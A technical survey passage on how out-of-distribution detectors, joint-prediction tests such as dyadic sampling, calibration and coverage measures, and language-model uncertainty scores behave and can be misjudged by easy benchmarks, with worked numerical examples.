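Replacing MCM with plain sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on the main benchmarks. The maximum logit is the level itself. Energy mostly follows the average similarity, so it also responds when the similarities rise overall, but the table shows it cannot replace the maximum logit.

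Whether sharpness or level is useful depends on the data. A typical ImageNet photograph fits one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so sharpness works well. A photograph of a bird fits many of the bird names in CUB-200, so its best match stands out less, but its level is higher than that of a picture of a chair. Satellite images don't fit any one of their class names much better than the rest. MCM's AUROC on EuroSAT was only 20%, so MCM usually rated the OOD photographs as more familiar than the satellite images.

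A detector's rank on ImageNet depends partly on the number of classes. De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of the ImageNet classes, eight for each subset size, and kept the OOD sets fixed. As the number of classes grew, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a different pattern in ordinary classifiers, with the maximum logit tying with the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and beating it on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier learns its logits from labelled images of its own classes, while CLIP's logits depend on how well images match names in general. We therefore can't assume that extra classes affect a ranking the same way in both kinds of model.

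If a detector fails because it doesn't measure level or sharpness, adding the missing property should help. De la Jara and colleagues tested this by converting each score to its percentile among ID images and using the lowest percentile. On average over ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST, adding level lowered MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 32.0%, while adding sharpness lowered it only to 37.5%. Their sharpness term also measures how far one part of the image stands out from the rest, which is probably why it helped MCM at all. For the maximum logit, adding sharpness lowered FPR95 from 40.2% to 31.2%, while adding level lowered it to 33.7%. Adding random noise to MCM made it worse.

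These results support the explanation, but De la Jara and colleagues developed the combination on the same five datasets. When they applied it to MCM on SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP, it made detection worse on both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200. The best detector can also change with the model. Among the five scores that use neither WordNet nor fitted features, the best one differed between CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a third model, PE-Core, in 7 of 13 comparisons.

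NegLabel fails for another reason. It lowered MCM's FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet-1K but raised it by 7 on CIFAR-100 and by 38 on MNIST. About 90% of the extra names it chose were the same for all three datasets, and they evidently suit photographs of everyday objects better than handwritten digits.

### Uncertainty and distance are not the same as being OOD

Li and colleagues argue that detection would remain unreliable even with few classes, good features and the right score for the data. A classifier's uncertainty shows how hard it is to choose between the known classes. A distance between features shows how unusual an input is in the respects the network has learned to measure. A user wants to know something else, which is whether the input came from a different source. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, and $p$ and $q$ are the ID and OOD densities, Bayes' rule gives

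$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Training a classifier on ID data provides no information about $q$ or $\pi$.

Uncertainty can therefore be high on ID inputs and low on OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, although the photographs are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was around 60%. Low uncertainty on OOD inputs can occur with only two classes and 3,072 input values. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks with about as much confidence as it had for real trucks.

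Collecting more ID data does not solve the problem, and it can make epistemic uncertainty less useful for detecting OOD inputs. With enough data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian last layer for three classes. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

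Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class, but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. With ImageNet-OOD as the test set, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 83% for a ResNet-18 and 56% for the largest DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but claim that scale cannot supply the missing information about $q$. Steady improvement is consistent with that claim. However, their results do not show that improvement must stop before detection is good enough for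 practical use.

Experiments that give detectors some information about $q$ support their diagnosis. Fort and colleagues gave their best CIFAR-100 network one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%. For a CLIP model with no further training, adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised AUROC from 69% to 95%. The features already contained most of what the detectors needed, but the detectors had no information about which differences mattered.

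A detector can be useful without estimating $P(\text{OOD} \mid x)$ correctly, as long as it gives most OOD inputs higher scores than most ID inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are OOD, and a detector accepts 95% of ID images and 33% of OOD images, as the best detector for EVA-02-L does on SSB-hard. It flags 112 images, of which 67 are OOD. Of the 888 it accepts, 3.7% are OOD, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. The 45 false alarms may also be worth checking by hand, because images with an uncertain label are more likely to be misclassified.

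But the benefit depends on which OOD images arrive. If they resemble those in Fi-ImageNet-1K, where the same network accepts 65%, then 7.1% of the accepted images are OOD. The user would see 80 flagged images instead of 112 and, without knowing $q$, could not tell from that count whether the detector was missing more OOD images or there were fewer of them.

### Weighing the explanations

High input dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for poor detection. Detectors fail on short DNA sequences and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and some succeed almost perfectly on bird photographs with 150,528 values each. However, none of these experiments changes dimension alone, so they don't rule out an effect. Shrinking ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels wouldn't isolate the effect of dimension either, because it would also remove details that distinguish similar classes. Dimension remains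 a good explanation for the failure of distances between raw pixels and for the large errors of density models, where small differences add up over thousands of values.

For detectors that use a trained classifier, the number and closeness of the classes explain more of the drop than high dimension does. The CLIP results suggest that closeness has the larger effect, though the way OpenOOD sorted its test sets exaggerates it. Better features reduce the difficulty from both. EVA-02-L and DINOv3-7B, for example, detect near-OOD images on ImageNet-1K at least as well as a ResNet-18 does on CIFAR-10, but both models' pretraining data may have included some of the "unknown" classes.

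The kind of data explains changes in ranking better than it explains the general drop. Changing it can reverse the order of two detectors even when the dimension, the network and the number of classes stay the same. Li and colleagues' argument explains why a detector can do well on every available test set and still miss a new kind of unfamiliar input. But it applies to CIFAR-10 as much as to ImageNet, so it doesn't explain the size of the drop or the changes in ranking.

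## Why can a test that works in two dimensions fail to tell methods apart in many?

Also, in high dimensions, two methods can differ greatly in how well they estimate uncertainty and still get the same score, because the test inputs never reveal the difference. The clearest cases involve predicting several outcomes together.

### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal prediction is about one input, while a joint prediction is about several inputs together, including how their outcomes depend on each other. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with a bag of coins. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

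A method that treats every toss as an independent 50:50 gives the correct probability for the first toss of any coin but not for the second. A coin that has landed heads once probably favours heads, so the correct probability of a second head is 2/3. The correct joint prediction for two tosses therefore gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order, while the independent method gives 1/4 to each of the four outcomes. Someone who earned money for every head and relied on the independent method would never learn which coins to toss.

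The joint log-loss is the NLL of all the outcomes together:

$$-\log p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau)$$

The joint log loss for ten tosses of one coin averages 5.85 nats for the correct method and 6.93 for the one that treats the tosses as independent. For a single toss, both methods average 0.69 nats.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) proves what this gap consists of. For a model with correct probabilities, the average advantage of joint prediction over separate predictions is the information that earlier outcomes carry about later ones:

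$$\sum_{i=2}^{\tau} I(y_i;\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the outcomes in a test batch carry no information about each other, the sum is zero, and the joint log-loss can't distinguish the correct method from the independent one.

### How often do random test points depend on each other?

Suppose the bag holds $M$ coins and the test picks ten at random, putting each one back. The chance that at least one coin comes up twice is

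$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{9}\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)$$

With 100 coins this is 37%, and with a million it is about 0.005%.

The same formula applies to points in space. If we divide the space into cells by cutting each input axis into ten equal parts, spread the test points evenly, and assume that outcomes are related only within a cell, then each cell acts like a coin. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten.

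| Input dimension | Cells | Chance that two of ten points share a cell | Points needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.96% | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 37% | 13 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 38 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.005% | 1,178 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000005% | about 118,000 |

In six dimensions, a test with ten random points almost never checks whether a method captures how outcomes depend on each other. The cells exaggerate this problem for smooth or simple functions, where one outcome can help predict outcomes at distant points.

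Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already found this problem in regression. The points in their random batches were almost uncorrelated, so the marginal predictions almost entirely determined the joint log-likelihood. They proposed giving every method the same means and variances, taken from a reference model, so that only the predicted correlations can affect the score. They also proposed building test batches from points that are highly correlated under the reference model.

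With these changes, seven methods differed clearly on eight UCI tables. On a scale from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average rank of 1.82, deep ensembles 1.91 and Monte Carlo dropout 4.73. Dropout was the worst overall, even though its marginal log-likelihoods were good.

### Dyadic sampling

Osband and colleagues propose a simpler way to get related test points, which they call dyadic sampling:

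1. Draw two inputs at random as anchor points.
2. Fill a batch of ten by choosing one of the two anchors at random each time.
3. Compute the joint log-loss on the batch, and average over many batches.

Every batch contains repeats, whatever the input dimension. A single anchor would also guarantee repeats, but it can't detect a method that treats all inputs as the same. In the bag of coins, such a method assumes that all coins share one unknown probability of heads. The table shows the average joint log-loss in nats for ten tosses.

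| Method | Ten different coins | One coin, ten times | Two coins, chosen at random each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 50:50 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| One shared probability | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.67 |
| Correct | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.17 |

Only the test with two coins distinguishes the correct method from both the independent method and the method that confuses all coins. The correct method ties with the independent one when there are ten different coins, and with the other when there is one coin.

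### Logistic regression

Osband and colleagues then tried the three kinds of test on logistic regression with $D$ inputs. They drew the inputs $x$ and the true weights $\phi$ from standard Gaussians, with labels that follow

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi^\top x / \rho}}, \qquad \rho = 0.01$$

Dividing by such a small $\rho$ makes the labels almost free of noise. (The paper prints a multiplication by $\rho$, which would make the labels nearly random and contradict its description of them.)

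The methods get no training data, so the optimal one averages over all the weights that $\phi$ might have. An uninformed one assigns each label an independent 50:50 probability. With ten random test points, their scores were indistinguishable above 100 dimensions. In five or more dimensions, their losses differed by less than a factor of two even with 10,000 random points. With dyadic sampling, ten points were enough to separate the losses by that factor in every dimension tested. A dyadic batch contains only two unknown labels, so the optimal method loses at most about $2 \log 2 = 1.39$ nats, compared with 6.93 for the uninformed one.

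The test seems to fail with 10,000 points for a different reason than it fails with ten. A plane through the origin in five dimensions can split 40 points into two classes in at most 184,342 ways, out of about a trillion possible labellings. The optimal method assigns probability only to these labellings, so its exact joint log-loss averages at most about 12 nats, compared with 28 for the uninformed method. Forty random points should therefore be enough to make the two methods' losses differ by a factor of two.

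But Osband and colleagues estimated the loss by averaging over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors. Hardly any random vector fits a long list of labels, so the estimate can come out far too high. Random batches can therefore fail because they are too short to contain enough dependence or so long that the loss is too hard to compute. Dyadic sampling avoids both problems because its batches are short and contain many repeats.

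### Neural networks in two dimensions and in 100

The two-dimensional test that inspired this work, *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), did tell methods apart. It generates random two-class problems from a small random neural network, so the true probabilities are known. It scores each method by how much its log-loss exceeds that of the true probabilities, for one input and for ten random inputs together.

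| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Excess loss, one input | Excess loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Deep ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

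A prior function is a fixed random network added to each member of an ensemble. Training corrects for it near the data, but the members' predictions still differ elsewhere. Stochastic gradient Monte Carlo approximates the exact posterior and needs far more computation than the other methods.

The first three scores barely separate the methods, and the single network even has the lowest ECE. Two methods are clearly ahead on joint loss. Joint loss also correlated strongly with the rewards missed over 50,000 choices in a bandit, a decision problem where a program repeatedly chooses among 1,000 options and learns only the result of the option it chose. Marginal loss had no significant correlation with the missed rewards. The options in the bandit had 50 dimensions, so the two-dimensional test gave a useful ranking for a much larger problem.

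The test no longer separated the methods when the group raised the input dimension to 100. With ten random test points, the joint scores were statistically indistinguishable from the marginal ones. Dyadic sampling separated the methods again and ranked them in the same order as random points had in two dimensions.

### Real datasets

The 2022 paper repeats the comparison on ten real datasets, from a table of iris flowers with four inputs to CIFAR-10 with 3,072. Osband and colleagues tuned each method separately for each dataset, with 10, 100, 1,000 or all of the training examples. On average, the tuned methods did not differ significantly in marginal loss but differed greatly in joint loss under dyadic sampling. The joint scores correlated at 0.94 with those on the artificial problems. Both findings held when the methods used all the training data.

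Dyadic sampling has a weakness on real data: each image has only one recorded label, so an image that appears five times in a batch has the same label every time. Suppose half of all annotators would call an image a 4 and half a 9. A method that predicts this split correctly loses $5 \log 2 = 3.47$ nats on the five copies, while one that assumes all annotators agree, with 4 and 9 equally likely, loses only 0.69. The test therefore rewards treating aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Osband and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume noise-free labels because an ordinary network classifies the datasets accurately, but this assumption is less convincing for their wine dataset, whose labels are tasters' scores.

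They call dyadic sampling a heuristic and accept that someone could design a method that does well on it but badly on large random batches. They argue that pairs of points are enough for a Gaussian process, which defines a distribution over functions through means and covariances. In other models, three points can depend on each other in ways that don't show up in any pair. The 2022 comparison also used only small networks and left out ImageNet.

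*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) includes tests on ImageNet. It adds a small network, the epinet, to an already trained ResNet. The epinet receives the ResNet's features and a random vector. Using the same vector for a whole batch makes the predictions depend on each other. Adding the epinet hardly changed the marginal scores, but the combined model had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s, with fewer parameters than two ResNet-50s.

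A method could do well on this test just by recognising exact copies of an image. The group therefore also cropped and flipped each copy at random, and the epinet stayed far ahead. However, the same group designed the method, the metric and the test.

### Does every user need good joint predictions?

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal argue in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) that marginal and joint scores suit different uses. A classifier that stays fixed after training and judges each image alone needs only good marginal predictions, so two methods that tie on marginal loss are equally good for that use. Joint predictions matter when a model learns from new outcomes or has to choose several things at once.

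Kirsch and colleagues also object that dyadic sampling only checks how a method updates its predictions on two repeated inputs. They suggest a more practical test. Bayes' rule turns a joint prediction into an updated prediction without retraining:

$$p(y \mid x, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n) = \frac{p(y, y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x, x_1, \dots, x_n)}{p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}$$

If the joint predictions are good, updating with Bayes' rule should work as well as retraining on the new examples. With Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST digits, updating did worse. Retraining on five especially informative examples raised accuracy by 2.0 points, but updating on them lowered it by 5.7 points. With random examples, retraining gained 1.8 points and updating gained nothing. Kirsch and colleagues call this an initial experiment, and it covers only one method.

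Joint predictions should help in drug discovery, because chemists test molecules in batches and gain little from choosing near-duplicates. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, compared several versions of the epinet on artificial functions with 1 to 64 inputs. The versions had similar marginal losses but different joint losses under dyadic sampling with altered copies. On a partly synthetic dataset, the best version then found an equally potent molecule in a fifth as many rounds as a greedy search. The greedy search also chose its batches by a different rule, so the joint predictions may not explain all of the improvement.

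Even a joint score can be insensitive to dependence between the predicted quantities. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) compares two forecasts of several quantities for each person. The forecasts have identical marginal predictions, but one samples the errors together and the other samples them separately. Sampling them together improved one joint score, the energy score, by only 2%, and another, the variogram score, by 31%.

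Some models don't have a single joint prediction to score. Tabular foundation models learn from millions of artificial tables, then predict one column at a time in a new table without further training. Users therefore build joint predictions for several columns in steps. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) found that the joint prediction depended on the order of the steps for every model and dataset tested. In one example, a model predicted a wine's quality without knowing its colour. Averaging its predictions for red and white wine, weighted by its own probability of each colour, gave a very different answer. Comparing the two answers requires no true labels, but a model can pass this check and still be wrong.

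### Calibration with many classes

A test can also need more data than is available when the number of classes grows. The usual ECE avoids this by using only the probability of the most probable class. If a classifier gives its first choice 60% and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, even if it always puts the other 40% on the wrong alternatives. That ECE would be misleading for a doctor who wants to rule out the second most probable disease.

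Measuring calibration separately for each class requires much more data. ImageNet-1K has 50 validation images per class. If about 50 predictions give a class a substantial probability and are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds five. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin of 80% predictions will miss 80% by 13 points on average, by chance. Averaging over 1,000 classes doesn't remove this error, because ECE uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. With all 50,000 images in ten bins, the same error is about half a point.

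Checking all the class probabilities together is harder still. If we round them to steps of 10%, there are 11 ways to divide the probability between two classes, 92,378 ways among ten and about 43 trillion among 100. Real classifiers use only a small share of these combinations, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images to cover them. NLL needs no bins and works with any number of classes, but it measures accuracy and calibration together.

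### Coverage for each kind of input

Average interval coverage can also hide failures on hard inputs. Suppose 90% of patients are easy to predict and 10% are hard. A method whose intervals always contain the true value for easy patients and never for hard ones has exactly 90% coverage. Conformal prediction with fixed-width intervals tends to err in this direction, with intervals too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones. Its guarantee still holds because it applies only to average coverage over all inputs.

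Measuring coverage within groups takes far more data as the groups become more detailed, because each yes-or-no fact about a patient doubles the number of groups. Ten such facts define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 test patients spread evenly leave about ten in each. If the true coverage is 90% in every group, the standard error of each group's measured coverage is 9.5 percentage points, and about 72 groups would show 70% or less by chance. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes 100 patients per group, or about 100,000 in total. With 20 facts, it takes about 100 million.

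Images and other continuous inputs hardly ever repeat exactly, so a test usually has only one true value for each input, and that value is either inside the interval or outside it. Estimating coverage for such an input means using results from similar inputs, which requires an assumption about what counts as similar. A test can also miss failures on small groups of inputs. If a method always fails on a group that makes up one in 1,000 inputs, a test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the failures lower the expected coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points.

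## Do easy tests also flatter uncertainty methods for language models?

A language model's output is high-dimensional, like its input. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Many of them differ only in wording. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer to a question about the capital of France.

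### Three ways to score an answer

Token probability measures how improbable the model's answer was. If the answer $y$ to a question $x$ has $L$ tokens, the score is

$$U(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

Longer answers tend to get higher scores because every token adds to the sum. A common variant, usually called perplexity, divides the sum by $L$.

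Semantic entropy measures agreement among several sampled answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute uncertainty over meanings instead of word sequences. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$, and

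$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

For example, a model asked ten times for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. The entropy of the exact wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero. If three of the ten answers were "Sydney" instead, the semantic entropy would be 0.61 nats.

Stated confidence is the simplest of the three. The user asks the model for the probability that its answer is correct.

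Researchers mostly test these scores on error detection. In this test, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

### Mostly short questions with one right answer

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, examined how 40 papers tested uncertainty methods for language models. Of the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the papers, 17 test question answering or common sense, and only one includes ambiguity on purpose. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, just 6.3% of requests are factual questions.

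Fifteen of the 22 benchmarks are multiple-choice or use a fixed set of labels. The model picks an option instead of writing an answer, so these tests remove the high-dimensional output that makes the problem hard.

### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why tests with one right answer are favourable to existing methods. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ for the possible answers with the true distribution $p^*$ of answers:

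$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If there is one right answer $y^*$, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is $-\log p(y^*)$. If the model gives no answer a probability above 50%, the right answer's probability is also at most 50%, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats. High entropy therefore always means high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model could be confident in a wrong answer, but this can't happen often if the model is accurate on average.

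The link no longer holds when a question has several valid answers. A model that assigns 50% probability to each of two answers has an epistemic uncertainty of zero if both are valid and equally common, and 0.69 if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same. Disagreement within an ensemble has the same problem. Three models might each put all their probability on a different answer, the greatest possible disagreement, while their average matches the true distribution perfectly.

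To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from the existing datasets MAQA, whose questions have several correct answers, and AmbigQA, whose questions can be read in several ways. They counted how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat (35%), 32 for fuel (36%) and 25 for oxygen (29%).

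The table shows the percentage of question pairs that each score ranked correctly by epistemic uncertainty, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Chance is 50%. TriviaQA has trivia questions with one right answer. Asterisks mark the datasets with added counts.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 91 | 55 | 66 |
| Sequence probability | 79 | 53 | 64 |
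| Disagreement among three models | 85 | 51 | 58 |

Across all six models and seven scores, the results ranged from 65% to 91% on TriviaQA and from 49% to 65% on MAQA*. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, several scores fell below chance.

However, matching Wikipedia's frequencies is a stricter requirement than answering correctly. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but it counts as very uncertain here because it gives heat and fuel almost no probability. Tomov and colleagues got similar frequencies from other text collections, but that doesn't answer this objection.

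### The same questions in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids the objection by accepting any valid answer. It also keeps the subject matter fixed by using three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the model should ask for clarification.

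The table shows AUROC in percent, first for the single-answer version and then for the version with several valid answers.

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.6 → 78.9 | 80.7 → 81.3 | 69.1 → 60.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 77.8 → 72.1 | 80.4 → 73.8 | 72.3 → 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 77.2 → 77.0 | 76.7 → 76.1 | 79.3 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 81.2 → 63.2 | 84.7 → 64.8 | 81.9 → 51.9 |
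| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 → 62.9 | 73.1 → 62.0 | 92.1 → 62.5 |

The two most accurate models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, have the largest drops. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a smaller model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeats it, while a larger one spreads its probability over several. If a model asked to "Name an animal that lives in the desert" gives ten desert animals a probability of 10% each, every answer is right, but each has an uncertainty of $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between a right and a wrong answer, the uncertainty is only 0.69 nats.

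GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong, which makes its results less precise. An AUROC of 73%, for example, has a standard error of about 5 points. That is still far too small to explain the 30-point drop in stated confidence.

Questions that need clarification cause the opposite problem. Models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on wrong answers to clear questions. They asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, probably in part because they were instructed to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer". Mixing these questions with the single-answer ones lowered the AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence from 92.1% to 66.2%, but hardly changed the AUROC of its sequence probability.

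The drop also occurs in newer models. Token probabilities aren't available for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, so the comparison covers only stated confidence and four measures of agreement among sampled answers. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve when a user discards the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding. All five scores were worse for both models when questions had several valid answers. Stated confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.21 for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, the score for counting distinct meanings among the sampled answers fell from 0.34 to −0.03, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

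One possible remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that an ambiguity signal helps predict errors from uncertainty. But the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, and such labels don't exist for every subject.

### Long answers

Ambiguity is not the only difficulty. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) removes ambiguity by generating tasks that each have one exact but long answer, such as multiplying two matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A program can check every item, such as a number in the matrix, and every line, such as a row.

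The tests covered more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Within a single answer, the AUROC for telling right items from wrong ones was between 45% and 70% for many models. When results from all the answers were pooled, the scores ranked whole lines significantly better than single items. The scores could therefore give a user some help in choosing which lines to check, but much less in finding the wrong number.

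The scoring may make single items look harder to rank than they are. Amit and colleagues compare items strictly by position, so if a model skips one DNA letter and copies the rest correctly, most of the later letters count as wrong. High confidence in those letters would be reasonable, but it lowers AUROC. They also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results on some tasks.

Length by itself was not the main cause of errors. In the DNA task, Amit and colleagues altered the items a model had already written and let it continue. Adding errors made the next item less likely to be correct, and errors across the whole earlier text mattered more than errors in the last ten items. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew when the share of earlier errors was held fixed, but 95% of that fall came within the first 67 items.

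Reasoning made the answers better but the confidence scores less useful for finding errors. Amit and colleagues compared models trained to reason with otherwise identical models, and also asked ordinary models to work step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms and lowered AUROC by 23%. ECE improved by 61%, but a further analysis attributed this to the higher accuracy and found no separate effect of reasoning. The higher accuracy may also explain part of the fall in AUROC, because reasoning may remove the errors that are easiest to detect and leave the harder ones.

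### Thresholds on unfamiliar topics

A user who wants to discard doubtful answers has to set a threshold, which AUROC does not require. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on one dataset, then measures the share they catch on TriviaQA. The table gives the average gap between the two shares, in percentage points, for four of the 19 methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

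| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| INSIDE, which uses the model's internal activations | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

A gap of 25 points means a user who aimed to catch 80% of the wrong answers might catch 55%. The detectors in OD-test had the same problem with misplaced thresholds. Semantic entropy was one of only four methods whose gap stayed below 10 points in every combination of model and dataset.

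Two smaller changes to the input, typing errors and earlier turns of a conversation, had little effect on most of the scores, but telling the model to be confident made many of them worse.

There is less evidence on methods that learn from labelled answers. Devic and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers proposing such methods did not test them under distribution shift. Evidence on other languages is also missing, since both *Why Don't You Know?* and *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* use only English questions.

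### How answer length can distort a ranking

To compute AUROC, researchers must decide which answers are right. Many have done so by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can favour some uncertainty scores over others. If the mistakes in judging correctness are independent of the uncertainty score, they pull AUROC towards 50%. But if the mistakes and the score both depend on the length of the answer, AUROC can be far too high.

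Suppose the reference answers to eight questions are all single words, and a model's answers are between one and eight words long. A common measure of overlap, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share. For an answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference, its F1 version is

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n + 1}$$

An answer without the reference word gets 0. If the cut-off is 0.5, a right answer of more than three words counts as wrong.

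| Words in the answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| $F_1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Counted as right? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Now suppose the model gave every word a probability of 80%. Sequence probability then gives an uncertainty of 0.22 nats per word, so it ranks the answers only by length. With the true labels, 8 of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, and AUROC is 50%. With the overlap labels, 11 of 12 pairs are in the correct order, and AUROC is 92%. Dividing by the number of words gives every answer the same score, and AUROC is 50% with either set of labels. With the overlap labels, sequence probability would therefore seem to beat the length-corrected score by 42 points, although neither indicates which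 answers are right.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real results from eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed depending on which of seven ways they used to judge correctness. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive when they judged correctness by shared words or embedding similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers.

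Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges but warn that they can have their own biases. If the same model supplies the uncertainty score and judges the answers, it may make the same mistakes in both roles. *Why Don't You Know?* used GPT-5 as the judge and compared 450 of GPT-5's decisions with a person's, finding 98% to 100% agreement. Amit and colleagues check answers with a program instead of a judge, which limits them to tasks with exact solutions.

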